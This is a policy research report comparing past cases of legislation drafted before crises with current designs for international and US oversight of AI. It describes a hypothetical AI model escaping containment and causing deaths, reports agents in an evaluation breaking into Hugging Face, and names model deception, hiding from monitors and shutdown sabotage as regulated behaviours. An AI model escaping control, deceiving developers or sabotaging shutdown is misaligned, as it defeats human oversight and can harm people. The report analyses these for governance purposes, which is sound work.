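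The memo probably helped by making the options familiar. Buying stakes in banks was one of the four, so officials had at least considered it. But many economists were calling for the same thing that autumn, and Britain announced its own programme on 8 October, so the Treasury would probably have bought stakes without the memo. Continuity of staff is easier to see, since Kashkari went on to run the office that spent the money.

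Officials could use powers they already had faster than they could get any draft passed into law. In July 2008 Congress had authorized a regulator to take over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without further approval. The regulator used that power on 7 September, though according to Swagel nobody had contemplated using it so soon. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed money market funds with an emergency fund it already had. The new law took two weeks and a failed vote to pass, even though Congress was badly frightened.

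### Elizabeth Warren's consumer agency

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began as a proposal by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, in an article, *Unsafe at Any Rate*, published in the journal *Democracy* in the summer of 2007. Warren pointed out that the government protected people from exploding toasters but not from mortgages likely to cost them their homes. She proposed a commission for financial products, modelled on the one that had overseen the safety of household goods since the 1970s. It would collect data, set rules for disclosure and review new products before companies could sell them.

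Some subprime lenders, which specialised in risky mortgages, had failed by then, but the worst of the crisis was more than a year away. The Obama administration proposed a consumer agency in June 2009, and Congress created the bureau in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act.

The article was an outline rather than a bill, so little of its wording could have survived, but its main concept did. One body became responsible for protecting borrowers, with power to write rules, inspect large lenders and take them to court. Other features changed. The bureau got a single director instead of a commission, and the Senate put it inside the Federal Reserve, with a guaranteed share of the central bank's money. The final law left out the power to review products before sale and the administration's proposal to make lenders offer a simple standard product, and it exempted car dealers.

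Rival designs existed too. In March 2008 the Treasury published a plan for reorganising financial regulation that included a separate regulator for business conduct. The Federal Reserve, which issued stricter mortgage rules that July, could also have kept the job. A Congress that wanted to help borrowers in 2010 might therefore have created a similar agency even if Warren had never written the article. It is less likely that Congress would have thought of mortgages as products with safety defects, an idea that made the agency much easier to explain.

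Sherman left open whether outsiders can gain influence by preparing plans in advance. Warren's plan did gain influence, but she was no longer an outsider when legislators voted on it. Congress had appointed her to chair the panel overseeing the bank rescue, and she had become one of the best-known critics of the banks. The president later chose her to set up the bureau. Few people who write AI proposals could count on having such prominence or an official position.

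Warren's agency also shows how much later governments can change an institution. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will, which Congress had tried to prevent. In 2025 Congress cut the limit on the agency's funding by almost half, and the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

### Reporting cyberattacks

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is a more recent American example. Congress created it in 2018 to recommend a strategy against cyberattacks, and it published its report in March 2020. That December, companies and agencies discovered that hackers had got into their networks through software made by SolarWinds. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires operators of important infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

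The commission had already recommended a reporting law, so the order of events fits the idea that prepared plans shape later laws. Sherman counts more than 80 recommendations and says the government carried out roughly 80% of them over the next five years. But the SolarWinds attack cannot explain all of that success, because about 25 of the recommendations were in the annual defence bill, which both chambers had approved a few days before the attack became public. The commission included four sitting members of Congress and wrote its proposals as legal text, so it could put clauses into a bill that Congress passes every year, with or without a crisis. Anyone with a short AI proposal and a friendly legislator could try the same route. The reporting law came 15 months after SolarWinds, and after a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline in May 2021, so it is hard to say which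 event led Congress to act.

### The nuclear accident treaties of 1986

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, on 26 April 1986. Soviet leaders told other countries nothing until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That summer, negotiators from about sixty countries agreed on the texts of two treaties in less than four weeks, and governments adopted both in Vienna on 26 September. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help.

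They could work that fast because most of the thinking was already done. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had written voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance, released in 1984, and on reporting accidents across borders, released in 1985. The agency's staff based the first drafts of the treaties on these guidelines. The notification treaty covers much of the same information as the 1985 guidelines, such as where the accident happened, what was released and which way the weather might carry it.

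The treaties written after Chernobyl are probably the best case for preparing a draft in advance. The drafters already had the earlier texts, and no government brought a complete alternative. Before the accident, many governments had preferred voluntary guidelines and agreements with their neighbours. Chernobyl changed the legal status of the texts more than their content, turning advice into an obligation.

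The treaties also kept the guidelines' limits. Neither set a minimum size for releases that a country must report, so the country that had the accident first judges whether to report it. Countries still had no duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The treaties did not set safety requirements for reactors either. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. This was partly because they wanted to keep control over their own power stations, but they also had no agreed text on reactor safety to use in 1986.

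An AI treaty could follow the same order, with governments first agreeing to exchange reports voluntarily and then making the reports compulsory after an accident. The hardest clause to agree on would again be the one defining which incidents are serious enough to report. Companies would prefer a high threshold, so it would be worth agreeing on a number before anyone has an accident they want to hide.

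### The health regulations of 2005

The International Health Regulations set out when countries must report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). By the 1990s they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 1995, after a plague outbreak in India and during an Ebola outbreak in what was then Zaire, member states asked WHO to revise the regulations.

Under the first attempt, a 1998 draft, countries would report syndromes, such as sudden fever with bleeding, before anyone knew the cause. WHO tested this in 21 countries and found that it did not work well. By 2002 its staff had switched to a plan for countries to report any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the disease. The work had no urgency, and most governments gave it little attention.

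SARS changed that. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, and Chinese officials did not tell WHO about it until February 2003. It spread to more than two dozen countries and killed 774 people. WHO used news reports and other unofficial sources to track the outbreak and advised travellers to avoid some cities, although the old regulations gave WHO no clear authority to do either. In May 2003 member states set up a group to finish the revision, and they adopted the new regulations two years later.

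The 2005 regulations use the approach WHO had worked out before SARS. They require a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, and they let WHO act on unofficial reports after asking the country to confirm them. SARS gave governments a reason to accept these clauses, and WHO had just shown it could act this way. The same staff worked on the revision before and after the outbreak, so nobody had to explain the idea to a new team.

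If SARS had arrived in 1998, governments in a hurry might have adopted the syndrome reporting in that year's draft, because it was the only new text available, and then found out that it failed. They avoided this because syndrome reporting was tested in a trial first. Some parts of an AI law could be tested in a similar way. For example, a few companies and an AI safety institute could use a draft incident form for six months and see whether the reports were useful.

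### The atomic plan of 1946

The American plan for international control of atomic energy was more detailed than most of the designs that succeeded. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government asked a small group to write the plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical thinking. Their report came out in March.

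The Acheson-Lilienthal Report expressed doubt that inspectors could police a world in which every country ran its own uranium plants. It proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium mines and operate all the dangerous plants itself, leaving safer uses to national governments under licence. If a country seized a plant, other countries would know at once and have time to react. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and said that no country could veto them.

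Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls later. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because it could not work without Soviet consent.

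In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, both sides could accept the fallback. Without a treaty, the United States kept its monopoly for a while and the Soviet Union continued building the bomb it tested in 1949. More careful drafting would not have changed this. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they gave it inspectors and a mission to spread peaceful uses of atomic energy, but left ownership of the plants to countries and companies.

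War Department lawyers drafted a bill for an American atomic energy commission in July 1945, before Hiroshima, and supporters introduced it in October. Scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against it because they feared military control and harsh secrecy rules. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which Congress amended and passed in 1946. The War Department's bill was ready early and had a powerful department behind it, but it still lost once its opponents had their own.

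### Do existing institutions matter more than new ones?

The three crises that Wilkinson and colleagues studied are mixed evidence for their view that it helps to have institutions in place beforehand.

The response to the financial crisis built on existing institutions. Central banks and finance ministries led it, and the Financial Stability Board grew out of an earlier forum. The Chatham House paper's chapter on past crises lists four reasons the response succeeded: harm to all the major economies, capable institutions, a shared understanding of the cause, and authority concentrated among a few actors. A single success is not enough evidence to tell which of the four mattered.

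The WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues credit Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then very new, with coordinating the response. But an independent researcher stopped the attack that evening by buying a web address, and some British hospitals had shut down their systems because central advice came too late. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards. Almost nothing changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues say was because no body had jurisdiction. The simpler explanation is that the attack ended too quickly to frighten governments into a treaty.

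COVID-19 is a difficult case for the claim that existing institutions help. WHO and its 2005 regulations were already in place, and WHO used the regulations' procedure to declare an emergency in January 2020, but countries still acted separately. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that WHO was already weak and had no means of enforcement. That is true, but it changes the claim to "strong institutions help", and testing that would require measuring the institutions' strength before the crisis.

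The other cases in this section give the claim some support. The FDA, the Treasury, the IAEA and WHO all existed beforehand. The consumer bureau was new, but it took over work from seven existing agencies. The 1946 plan, which required a new and powerful international authority, was never adopted. It also required far more of governments than the other plans did, so its failure may have had little to do with the institution being new.

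Diplomats argued over proposals for the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases in public meetings for years. The amendment is Wilkinson and colleagues' best example of a text drafted in advance, but it doesn't fit their description of drafts that sit "patiently in government offices" until an emergency or a shift in opinion. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed another the same year. By 2015, India, the European Union and a group of island states had also proposed texts. In the final deal, India, Pakistan and several Gulf states got the extra time they had bargained for, which was more than other developing countries received.

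The Kigali Amendment is good evidence for proposing a text early within an existing treaty system and debating it every year, although no crisis prompted the amendment. The ozone treaty it amended already had an amendment procedure, a fund to help poorer countries and a panel of technical experts.

### What did people reuse?

| Case | Earlier work | Wording | Concept | Staff | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
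| Drug law, 1938 | Bill of 1933 | Much | Most, but not safety review before sale | FDA officials | FDA |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Memo with four options | None known | Asset purchases in the law, bank shares in practice | Kashkari | Treasury |
| Consumer bureau, 2010 | Article of 2007 | Little or none | A regulator for financial products | Warren | New, inside the Federal Reserve |
| Nuclear treaties, 1986 | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Some | Nearly all | IAEA staff | IAEA |
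| Health regulations, 2005 | Work since 1995 | Some | The approach of 2002, not that of 1998 | WHO staff | WHO |
| Atomic control, 1946 | Report of March 1946 | None | A faint trace in the IAEA | None | None created |

Drafters reused wording mainly where the earlier text was already close to the legal form they needed, as when a bill became a law and guidelines became a treaty. The memo and the article supplied ideas, and others had to write the clauses under pressure. An institute that wants its exact words in an AI law should therefore write a bill, but an outline may be enough if it mainly cares what kind of agency is created.

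In all five cases that produced something, people who had worked on the earlier text were still involved at the end, so it is hard to separate the text's influence from theirs. The FDA officials who wrote the 1933 drug bill could have produced something similar from memory in 1938 if the bill had been lost. If those officials had all left, the bill might have had much less influence on their replacements. A think tank that published a design and then closed would need its text to succeed without the people who wrote it, and that did not happen in any of the six cases.

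The people who wrote the plans were also best placed to notice their flaws. FDA officials could see that their bill did not require safety tests, and WHO staff dropped syndrome reporting after their own trial. For AI, it may be worth funding a few people to keep working on a draft for ten years, testing it and moving in and out of government, even if that leaves less money for new drafts.

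## Which designs for AI oversight already exist, and how complete are they?

One of four international designs written outside legislatures is close to a full treaty text, and the other three are outlines. All four leave out much of what an oversight body needs to start work, especially staff, money and a way to appeal its decisions.

### Four designs

The most complete design is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. They say governments lack the political will for this today, but they wrote fifteen articles so that leaders would have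 a draft to negotiate from if they became alarmed. The preamble follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspections of suspected sites follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. This borrowing should help if arms control officials, like trade negotiators, prefer text they already know.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let companies keep developing AI but commit governments to a pause if the danger became too great. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory first published the idea in 2024 in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compared it with other proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and turned it into a short list of provisions.

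The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a convention to govern an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI would speed up technological progress as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The research organisation Forethought published the proposal in early 2026. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once AI passed a set threshold. During that month, delegates would draft treaties on AI itself and on questions it might raise, such as who owns resources in space, what rights digital beings have, and how to preserve democracy once armies no longer need people. MacAskill calls the plan a "very high-level sketch" and does not currently plan to develop it.

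*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes starting with a broad treaty on goals and principles. Governments would then add narrower treaties, called protocols, one at a time. The paper lists nine possible protocols and gives priority to one on catastrophic risks. It argues for preparing early partly because governments might otherwise respond badly to a sudden AI crisis.

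Other designs are less developed or have a different purpose. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommends a single framework with annexes for governments to negotiate. The campaign group PauseAI wants a summit to agree on a treaty for a global pause. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint for a US federal framework that OpenAI published in June 2026.

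### What would start the restrictions?

Once the MIRI draft was in force, its limits would apply all the time, not only after a danger sign. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. The ban would start slightly below the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

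The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their top speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. People with unmonitored chips could therefore run small experiments but would find it impractical to train a banned model.

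This only works if training does not become much more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much in two years as 9 × 10²⁴ do today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

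Drafters disagree widely about where to set such limits. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the highest limit is 10,000 times the lowest, ranging from 10²¹ operations in a 2023 draft treaty on a computing cap to 10²⁵ in PauseAI's plan.

Under the Conditional Treaty, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would choose the limit themselves and test models above it during development. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the trigger as a finding by the institutes that the risks have become unacceptable. But the provisions contain two standards. The first is that the institutes should be convinced a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk. The second is that governments must pause its development if the institutes determine that it *does*. If the tests are inconclusive, training would stop under the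 first standard and continue under the second.

Tests are likely to be inconclusive. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to design tests whose results would clearly persuade politicians, such as a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon. Governments could agree on such a test before a crisis, even if they could not agree on a treaty.

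MacAskill would have a panel of experts decide when the threshold had been passed, using measures of AI performance, investment and economic growth as guidelines. The proposal doesn't specify who appoints the panel. Whoever appoints it could choose experts known to think an intelligence explosion is very close, or impossible.

CIGI's protocol has four levels of risk. AI with negligible risk would face no common rules, and AI with manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop AI with a higher but tolerable risk, and nobody could develop AI with an unacceptable risk. Governments would still have to decide where each level begins. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core typically has to be below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can calculate a reliable figure like that for an AI model, so Cass-Beggs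 and colleagues would have regulators use the more cautious estimates. The choice of estimate could determine a model's risk level. If respectable estimates of the chance of a catastrophe ranged from one in a million to one in fifty, regulators would have to treat the chance as one in fifty.

### Who would decide, and who could inspect?

The United States and China would run the MIRI agreement through an Executive Council, which could expand later. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that sets the detailed rules. Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. They would still have a strong reason to join, because the agreement would deny AI chips to outsiders.

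The voting rule would let China or the United States block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because the council has to approve inspections by consensus and the text makes no exception for the member concerned. Yet any country with "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act alone, by cyberattack or even a military strike on a data centre. Under the draft, force is a last resort and sanctions would normally come first. The council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus, so China or the United States could also block a finding against itself.

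A country could thus need more approval to inspect a building than to bomb it. This is probably the draft's worst flaw, although other clauses reduce it by placing inspectors at declared sites, letting governments use their own satellites and spies, and giving whistleblowers legal protection and asylum. But inspections matter most at hidden sites, where inspectors would not already be present.

The Conditional Treaty leaves enforcement to each government and has no rule for disagreements between institutes, such as when American testers find a Chinese model too dangerous and Chinese testers do not. The American and British institutes have tested models together, but China had no official institute when the paper appeared, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations doing similar work.

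CIGI's design has more institutions, five in all: a council to make political decisions, a commission to give scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, an adjudicator to settle disputes, and a joint laboratory. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) discusses the laboratory's design separately. Decisions on global risks are supposed to come from a "globally representative process", unlike MIRI's two-country council, but the paper does not propose a voting rule.

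CIGI suggests leaving most institutions out of the first treaty so that states can agree on it quickly. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) would put specific obligations and ways of carrying them out in the framework itself, at least where states already agree. This would probably take longer to negotiate but leave less to settle in an emergency.

MacAskill's convention would admit delegates from countries that verifiably paused their AI development. The United States would probably still make the final decisions, because MacAskill doubts that it would accept a plan giving others more power.

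### How complete are they?

In this table, 2 means clauses that governments could start negotiating from, 1 means an outline, and 0 means nothing specific.

| What a working body needs | MIRI draft | Conditional Treaty | MacAskill's convention | CIGI framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 1: articles, but no rule for entry into force | 1: a treaty | 1: a US promise | 1: a treaty with protocols |
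| Trigger | 2: limits in numbers | 1: institutes' judgement | 1: experts' judgement | 1: four risk levels |
| Membership and voting | 2: US and China, by consensus | 1: must include both, no voting rule | 1: countries that pause, US probably decides | 1: a council, no voting rule |
| Access to information | 2: registers and inspections | 1: audits and cloud reports | 0 | 1: a duty to cooperate |
| Enforcement | 2: from sanctions to force | 1: national governments | 0 | 1: sanctions, procedures unwritten |
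| Budget and staff | 1: who pays, but not how much | 1: existing institutes, no budget | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal | 1: complaints by states only | 0 | 0 | 1: an adjudicator, mainly for states |
| Amendment | 2: by the council | 1: institutes revise the limit | 0 | 1: by the council |
| Total out of 16 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The scores measure how complete each design is, not how good it is. The MIRI draft gets full marks for enforcement even though many governments would reject its clause permitting military strikes. MacAskill's proposal scores low partly because it deliberately sets aside a time for writing rules instead of writing them.

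Bills for national bodies tend to be more specific about money and deadlines. The Great American AI Act draft would give its oversight office $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The FRONTIER Act would give outside auditors 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk so that the government could consider an emergency order, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

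### Why the missing parts are hard to improvise

The designs score lowest on appeal and on budget and staff, with two out of a possible eight points in each category. Staff are hard to find quickly because few people can do the work. An inspector under the MIRI draft would have to read a company's training code and judge whether it used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together employ around 5,000 technical researchers. After an accident, many of the people best qualified to investigate would be working for the company under investigation or its competitors.

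Monitoring equipment also takes time to develop. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors. An oversight body for AI would want similar devices built into chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop devices secure enough to withstand a government's secret attempts to cheat. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. Until such devices exist, inspectors would have to be present at the data centres, or the chips would have to be switched off.

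Writing an appeals procedure is easier than finding inspectors, but officials in an emergency have little reason to do it. The Treasury's first draft of the 2008 bank rescue bill, for example, ruled out court review. A company ordered to abandon an expensive training run would probably go to court even if the law didn't provide for an appeal. If the designers hadn't chosen a court and a deadline, a judge might suspend the order for months, or the government might ignore the company's valid objections.

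Agreement on a legal basis can be slow too. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) reports that the Council of Europe's AI convention took about two years to negotiate. MacAskill's convention would give delegates a month to agree on several treaties covering harder subjects. MacAskill expects AI to help them deliberate, and expects that planning the convention would lead people to do much of the drafting beforehand. The nuclear accident treaties of 1986 show that a few weeks can be enough when guidelines already exist, but nobody has agreed guidelines on the rights of digital beings.

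Some of these gaps are defensible, because figures go out of date and governments are more likely to sign a text that leaves details for later. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. But the IAEA had existed for more than a decade when that treaty took effect in 1970, while the MIRI draft would leave the details to a body with no staff, office or director. In this respect the Conditional Treaty is more practical despite its lower score, because some of the institutes it relies on already test models.

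### Thirty days with the MIRI draft

The table follows the MIRI draft through the first month of a hypothetical crisis. A model that an American company is still training escapes from its test environment. It copies itself onto rented servers in three countries and shuts down hospital computers for two days, and patients die. The scenario optimistically assumes that the US and Chinese governments both decide that week to use the draft.

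| Days | Task | What the draft provides | Decisions left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Stop the model and its copies | Orders to pause training | Who can shut down copies that are already running? |
| 3–7 | Make the text binding | Fifteen articles | What legal form does it take? How many countries must join? Does any of it apply before ratification? |
| 5–10 | Finish the definitions | The main limits | Who writes the annexes, and what goes in them? |
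| 8–12 | Set up the technical body | A director chosen by the council, and seven divisions | Who is in charge until then? Where is the office? How many staff does it have, and what does each country pay? |
| 12–20 | Inspect a suspected hidden data centre | Access within 24 hours of the council's approval | What happens if the suspected government votes no? Who is on the list of inspectors? |
| 15–30 | Bring the chips under monitoring | A register and monitored sites within 120 days | Which sites come first? Who compensates the owners? |
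| 20–30 | Tighten a limit urgently | A change by the director that lasts 30 days | Can one government veto it before the 30 days are up? |

Choosing the legal form alone could take the whole month. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make some international agreements without that vote, but a successor can usually abandon them more easily. The paper calls its text an "Agreement" and another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "Treaty", but neither word determines what American law would require. The 120-day deadline for the chips starts when the agreement enters into force, and none of the fifteen articles defines when that is.

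The annexes would take a lot of work. Seven bracketed notes in the draft mark details left for them, including the exact definition of an AI chip and how to monitor chip factories. Companies would lobby hard over both, because a slightly narrower definition could exempt a whole product line.

The draft would help least with the model that caused the crisis. Its emergency powers cover training limits, the size of unmonitored chip groups and the boundaries of restricted research. No article clearly lets anyone shut down a trained model that falls short of superintelligence, and copies of such a model might be running on groups of chips too small to monitor. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because controlling the use of finished models would be more invasive. When they wrote, it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much just by running. That assumption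 is no longer safe, because AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

The draft is much more useful for finding chips. Very large data centres are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think officials could locate them within days or weeks. Their commentary includes a faster timetable than the 120-day deadline. Officials would start monitoring sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days, and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30. They could adopt that timetable on the first day without waiting for the annexes.

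The appendices also list smaller steps that do not need a treaty, such as a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, a hotline between their officials, and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments could probably arrange all of these within a month. Someone could now draft a two-page interim agreement that combines these steps with a temporary freeze on the largest training runs and names an acting director. The governments could then sign it while they negotiated the rest.

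## What happened to existing AI proposals after the incidents of 2026?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the AI bills that its members had ready that summer, though several had gained much more attention. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. In September, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. The months that followed are a small test of what having a bill drafted in advance can achieve.

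### Which texts came first?

| Date | Text or event | Written before the disclosures? |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill (S. 2938) | Yes |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Yes |
| Late June | AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes |
| 13 July | Date stamped on the AI Kill Switch Act | Yes |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | |
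| 23 July | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Mostly |
| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act, on the security of AI agents | No |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No |
| 15 September | Senators Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz are still negotiating an unpublished bill | Partly, since it builds on an older one |

The oldest proposal was a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Under it, the Energy Department would test advanced models, and developers that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

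The Great American AI Act drew heavily on earlier bills and state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists twelve earlier bipartisan bills that the Act incorporated, on subjects from whistleblowers to liquid cooling. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the Act's rules for the most advanced models closely followed laws in California and New York and a bill then awaiting the governor's signature in Illinois. Khan notes that OpenAI had published its own framework two days before the Act appeared.

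*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June, the Trump administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. It also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Because these events came before the Hugging Face incident in July, it is hard to attribute everything that happened later to that incident.

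### When did work on the Kill Switch Act begin?

The AI Kill Switch Act appears to have been drafted before the incident became public. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the incident in their announcement. But the text they posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out this sequence, although its headline uses "introduced" for a bill that had only been drafted.

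The stamp gives only the latest date drafting could have begun. The file code beside it ends in 13, which probably means this was the thirteenth version, so the work may well go back to June. That would fit the sponsors' other statements. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also cites the action against Anthropic, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Lieu later wrote about that episode that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

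The House had a shutdown bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure because its sponsors had already written one. This is fairly good evidence that preparation helps legislators introduce a bill sooner.

### What did the incident add to the FRONTIER Act?

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made the FRONTIER Act from the rules for advanced models in their June draft, leaving out the parts on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stamped the morning of 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, mentioned the incident in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office. The July bill is stricter than the June draft in several ways, but the incident may not be the reason.

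| Provision | June draft | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
| Does a model deceiving its developer count as an incident? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest developer covered | Over $50 million in revenue | No minimum revenue | No minimum revenue |
| Register with details of ownership | No | New York and Illinois | Yes |
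| Whistleblower protection | Yes | California and Illinois | No |
| Emergency orders to suspend a model | No | No | Yes |

The revised FRONTIER Act adopted rules that New York already had on the deadline, deception, coverage and ownership. The drafters could have made all four changes by comparing their June draft with New York's law, or by listening to people who had done so. Another co-sponsor, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill.

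The bill's emergency orders would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. Neither the June draft nor the state laws had this power, so it is the provision most likely to have been added because of the incident. However, a section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office that describes the power has 21 July in its file name, so the drafters probably wrote it before OpenAI's disclosure, though perhaps not before Hugging Face's. The June action against Anthropic may have influenced them more than the incident did. The bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not use export law for that purpose again.

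The clearest addition proposed because of the incident was language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, also a co-sponsor, said the bill merely assumed that companies would contain their models. According to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), he wanted explicit guidelines and a committee session in September to amend the bill. The rival Energy Department bill that Biometric Update described in 2025 had already partly filled this gap by calling for "containment protocols".

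The state laws influenced the FRONTIER Act more visibly than the incident did. This supports the earlier suggestion that drafters should borrow clauses from statutes already in use. It also counts somewhat against writing model laws from scratch, because the text that shaped the federal bill had gone through state legislatures.

The July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections and its $300 million for the oversight office. *Congress moves at tech pace* finds that the bill provides nothing for the new under secretary who would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar criticism in its title. Evidently even members of Congress with professional drafters leave the same gap as the international designs, which include little on budgets and staff.

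### Would the bills have applied to the incident?

The posted Kill Switch text might not have allowed a shutdown order against OpenAI. It covers a model that escapes control, hides its actions from a monitor or sabotages a shutdown, even if nobody is hurt. But it covers such behavior only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the event may not qualify.

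A government lawyer could reply that the test was over once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would have a strong reason to dispute its meaning. The exemption is sensible, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but Lieu and Moran wrote it before they knew that a test could end with a break-in at another company.

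The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours. Its list of reportable events includes loss of control, which *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The emergency orders would almost certainly not have applied, since they require an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

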